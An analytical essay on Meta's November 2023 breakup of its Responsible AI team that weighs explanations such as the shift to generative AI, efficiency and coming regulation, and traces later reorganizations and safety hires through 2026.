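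Meta may have decided quickly to break up its Responsible AI team. Four weeks before the breakup, it told the UK government that it was continuing to invest in the team. Either it had not yet made the decision, or the people who wrote the statement did not know about the decision or did not mention it.

### Moving specialists closer to products

Spokesman Jon Carvill said the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs", according to The Decoder. Meta wanted the specialists closer to the development of its core products, and said those joining the Generative AI organization would still support responsible AI work across the company.

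Carvill's remark about scale could refer to the reach of shared models and tools, although Meta did not say so. Many products can use the same generative model, so a specialist who improves how Meta trains or tests that model can improve all of them at once. A central team that advises one product group at a time has to repeat much of its work. Specialists in AI infrastructure could have a similar effect if they built fairness tests into tools that engineers already used. This would be a real advantage for a team of about 25 people in a company of more than 66,000.

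Kashyap Kompella, who runs the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, also saw some logic in the move, telling TechTarget that ethics specialists and engineers could both gain from understanding each other's goals, methods and constraints. RAI had spent a lot of time negotiating with teams that owned the systems it wanted to change. A specialist who works on a product every day is more likely to hear about a design choice while it is still easy to change.

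But Meta had made a similar promise in June 2022, when it decentralized its AI organization. Meta (2022) wrote that centralized approaches fail when "the last mile proves to be too far for downstream teams". Giving AI systems back to the product groups was supposed to solve this. In March 2023, the company told Fortune that RAI's staff were now working more closely with product design groups. If that had gone well, it is unclear why they needed to move closer again in November.

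The 2022 reorganization probably did little to integrate RAI, because it moved the team to Social Impact rather than to the groups whose models RAI examined. If so, November 2023 was the first time Meta placed most of RAI's specialists beside engineers building a major AI product, and in March Meta had overstated how close the team was to products.

A bigger problem is that the Generative AI organization did not own many of the systems RAI had worked on. The team's best-known work concerned models that moderate posts, rank content or choose who sees an ad. The move brought most of its members closer to chatbots and image generators, but not to those older systems, which still affected billions of people. Meta's promise of company-wide support was meant to cover the older systems, but the company announced no budget or staff for it, and people whose managers are trying to launch a chatbot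 will probably prioritize that work.

### The move to generative AI

Most of the team went to the Generative AI organization, so Meta's growing interest in generative AI is an obvious explanation for the breakup. The dates support it only in part:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Meta forms the Generative AI organization and releases its language model Llama |
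| October 2023 | Meta begins offering generative AI tools to all advertisers |
| 16 November 2023 | Meta presents new image-editing and video-generation tools |
| 18 November 2023 | The Information reports the breakup of RAI |

Meta left RAI in Social Impact for about nine months after it formed the new organization, so that change cannot explain the breakup by itself. By the autumn, though, Meta had products to release. Its advertising tools could produce image backgrounds and variations of written text, and Kaur also mentions Meta AI, a chatbot that could generate photorealistic images. A company releasing such products needs people who can test them for harmful or unfair results, and RAI had people with relevant experience.

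Meta's spending plans also fit this timing. On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg said that AI would be "our biggest investment area in 2024", in both engineering and computing resources. PYMNTS reported that Meta would give some non-AI projects lower priority and hire for AI roles. The team had AI skills and sat inside a group that served nonprofits, so it was easy to move.

Generative AI explains well where most of the team went, and fairly well when they moved. It explains the team's earlier decline less convincingly, because RAI had probably begun to turn towards compliance work by mid-2022, before ChatGPT set off the rush to build generative products.

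The needs of the new organization also do not explain why Meta kept no central team. It could have moved 15 people and left ten to work on ranking, advertising and moderation, much as Microsoft had kept a central office. Meta's managers may have thought ten people were too few to be useful, or may not have wanted a separate team of any size.

### Cost and efficiency

Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that Meta may have broken up RAI to support its year of efficiency. "It's streamlining and refocusing on core products," Lai said. Michael Bennett, the responsible AI lead at Northeastern University, suggested that the company may have wanted the team to contribute more to revenue.

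The breakup makes little sense as a way to save money. Meta kept paying the people it reassigned. Dismissing all 25 of them would have saved $25 million a year if each had cost $1 million, which is probably too high. Meta reported a net profit of $39.1 billion for 2023, up 69% from the year before, or an average of more than $25 million every six hours.

Meta's managers already knew in November 2023 that profits had recovered, although the full-year results didn't come out until February 2024. The company had earned about $25.1 billion by the end of September, more than the $23.2 billion it earned in all of 2022. It also forecast that total expenses would rise from $88 billion in 2023 to between $94 billion and $99 billion in 2024, partly because it intended to hire more people in priority areas.

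Meta's high profits do not rule out efficiency as a motive, since cost control had helped produce them. Its revenue rose 16% in 2023 while its costs rose only 1%. The company also kept making cuts once it was doing well. *Meta’s ‘permanent’ efficiency layoffs affected about 100 employees* (Hays, 2024) describes another round of reorganizations in October 2024 that affected engineers as well as business staff. Small cuts to teams had been frequent that year.

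Efficiency is a more plausible reason if it refers to how Meta organized its work. RAI was the kind of separate expert group that Zuckerberg had blamed in March 2023 for creating extra work for product teams. Once RAI's members joined the product organization, that organization could decide how much of their advice to take without negotiating with another department.

In this form, Lai's explanation is hard to distinguish from Meta's own. The same transfer could give specialists more influence or only leave engineers with fewer outside objections to answer. The outcome depends on what the former RAI members worked on afterwards, which Meta has not published.

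The transfer may also have filled some vacancies, because Meta had hired fewer people in 2023 than planned. But Meta was already hiring again, and another 25 people would have made little difference, even if a few had rare skills.

### Preparing for regulation

Bennett also suggested that Meta might be preparing for new laws. President Joe Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety and security in October 2023, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Bennett thought Meta might expect that within six to 12 months, compliance would become more pressing than advice from an internal ethics team.

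There is no direct evidence that new regulation prompted the breakup, and RAI would have been an odd team to break up for that reason. The team had reportedly turned to compliance work already, so its members should have been useful for what Bennett had in mind. However, Meta could have transferred that work to its lawyers or product teams.

Alan Pelz-Sharpe of the analyst firm Deep Analysis was more pessimistic, telling TechTarget that making AI systems truly safe takes too much time and money to make business sense unless someone enforces the rules. The housing-ads settlement is consistent with this view, since it still bound Meta after the breakup, while no similar obligation protected RAI's voluntary consultations.

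### Independence inside a product group

Kompella advises companies to involve ethics teams during development and also to keep a separate layer of governance to oversee risk, legal matters and compliance. The November breakup moved Meta's specialists closer to its engineers, but it also removed a central team that could examine fairness across the company.

Critics put more weight on that loss. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, listed RAI among the safety, privacy and accuracy programmes that Meta had ended or weakened. They were writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. In their view, the trend also removed employees who might object to a product or become whistleblowers.

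RAI was less independent than this criticism may suggest. It answered to Meta's executives and had no veto over new products.

The Responsible AI team's separate chain of command could still matter. Suppose a specialist finds that a chatbot gives worse answers in one dialect, and that fixing the problem would delay the release by a month. In a separate team, the specialist can take the finding to a manager with no release date to protect, but in the product group, the specialist's own manager may be responsible for the release. The specialist may find it easier to get small problems fixed there, because the engineers are close by, but harder to argue for delaying the whole product.

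The members' new duties were also unclear. O'Donnell (2023), in *Meta sheds dedicated Responsible AI team in human resources re-shuffle*, questioned whether they would keep their full remit, which had included consulting people with relevant "lived experiences". Meta said they would support work across the company, but this did not settle the question. When it disbanded the Responsible Innovation team, Meta had also said it remained committed to that team's objectives (Fortune, 2022). A company would probably say this whether or not it planned to continue the work.

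Some criticism came from David Evan Harris, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2023, on the RAI team and on the Civic Integrity team, where Harris worked against election interference. Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, told a US Senate subcommittee that "those teams do not exist" any more and called voluntary self-regulation "a myth".

Harris's main example was Facebook's competition with TikTok. In 2018 Facebook tried to show people fewer viral videos and more from their friends and family. Harris argued that TikTok took advantage of this change, and that Meta later promoted short videos itself to win back users. If that is right, a separate ethics team would not have been enough to protect users either, because executives could overrule it whenever a competitor gained ground. The example does not show that such teams are useless, though, and Harris was arguing for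 binding laws, not giving an inside account of the breakup.

### Whether the work lasted

RAI's former members are difficult to trace inside Meta. Harris had left by the end of 2023, but it is unclear whether before or after the breakup. Some of the team's work lasted in some form, since Meta was still updating its system cards in 2026. Later changes at the company give only indirect evidence about the rest of its work, and none shows what RAI would have done if it had survived.

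Meta did not keep its November 2023 structure for long. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that chief product officer Chris Cox divided the company's AI work between a products team and a unit called AGI (artificial general intelligence) Foundations. Former RAI members who were still working on generative AI in May 2025 probably had to change teams or managers again.

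Some of Meta's rules for its chatbots suggest that checks on generative AI were weak after the breakup. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji discuss an internal policy document that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to help users argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Meta changed its limits on sexual conversations with minors after news reports about them. One would expect a fairness team to object to the rule about race, but nobody has reported whether former RAI members saw the document. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, so having staff responsible for ethics evidently did not prevent these rules.

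In 2025 Meta also reportedly moved to have AI carry out the risk reviews of new products and features that people had traditionally done. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argued that AI can only repeat patterns from earlier reviews and so cannot identify new risks. That is too strong, because AI systems have since solved problems that no person had solved. Their concern about standards is more persuasive, because an AI reviewer trained on Meta's past decisions may approve the kinds of products that Meta wrongly approved before. But product risk reviews were not mainly RAI's job, so automating them is not direct evidence that Meta abandoned the team's work.

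In October 2025 Meta moved to cut about 600 AI jobs. The cuts affected FAIR and teams working on AI products and infrastructure, but spared the laboratory that developed Meta's large language models, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (Nusca, 2025). Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Zuckerberg had made a similar argument in March 2023. RAI's members had moved into generative AI and infrastructure, so some of them may have been at risk, but Nusca does not mention them. They became even harder to trace in May 2026, when Meta reassigned 7,000 workers to AI-related jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

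Meta was still recruiting safety specialists that summer. In June it hired three founders of Virtue AI, an AI security startup, to test and improve its safety protocols (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*). By 2 October it was letting go of the employees it had hired from the startup. Meta blamed clashing work styles, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. Spokesman Andy Stone said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division, remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk.

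The hiring suggests that Meta thought it needed more safety expertise, and the quick departures suggest that it had trouble using the expertise it hired. But Virtue AI's specialists worked on security, while RAI had mostly worked on fairness. Meta could have invested heavily in the kinds of safety work Stone mentioned and still done little of what RAI used to do.
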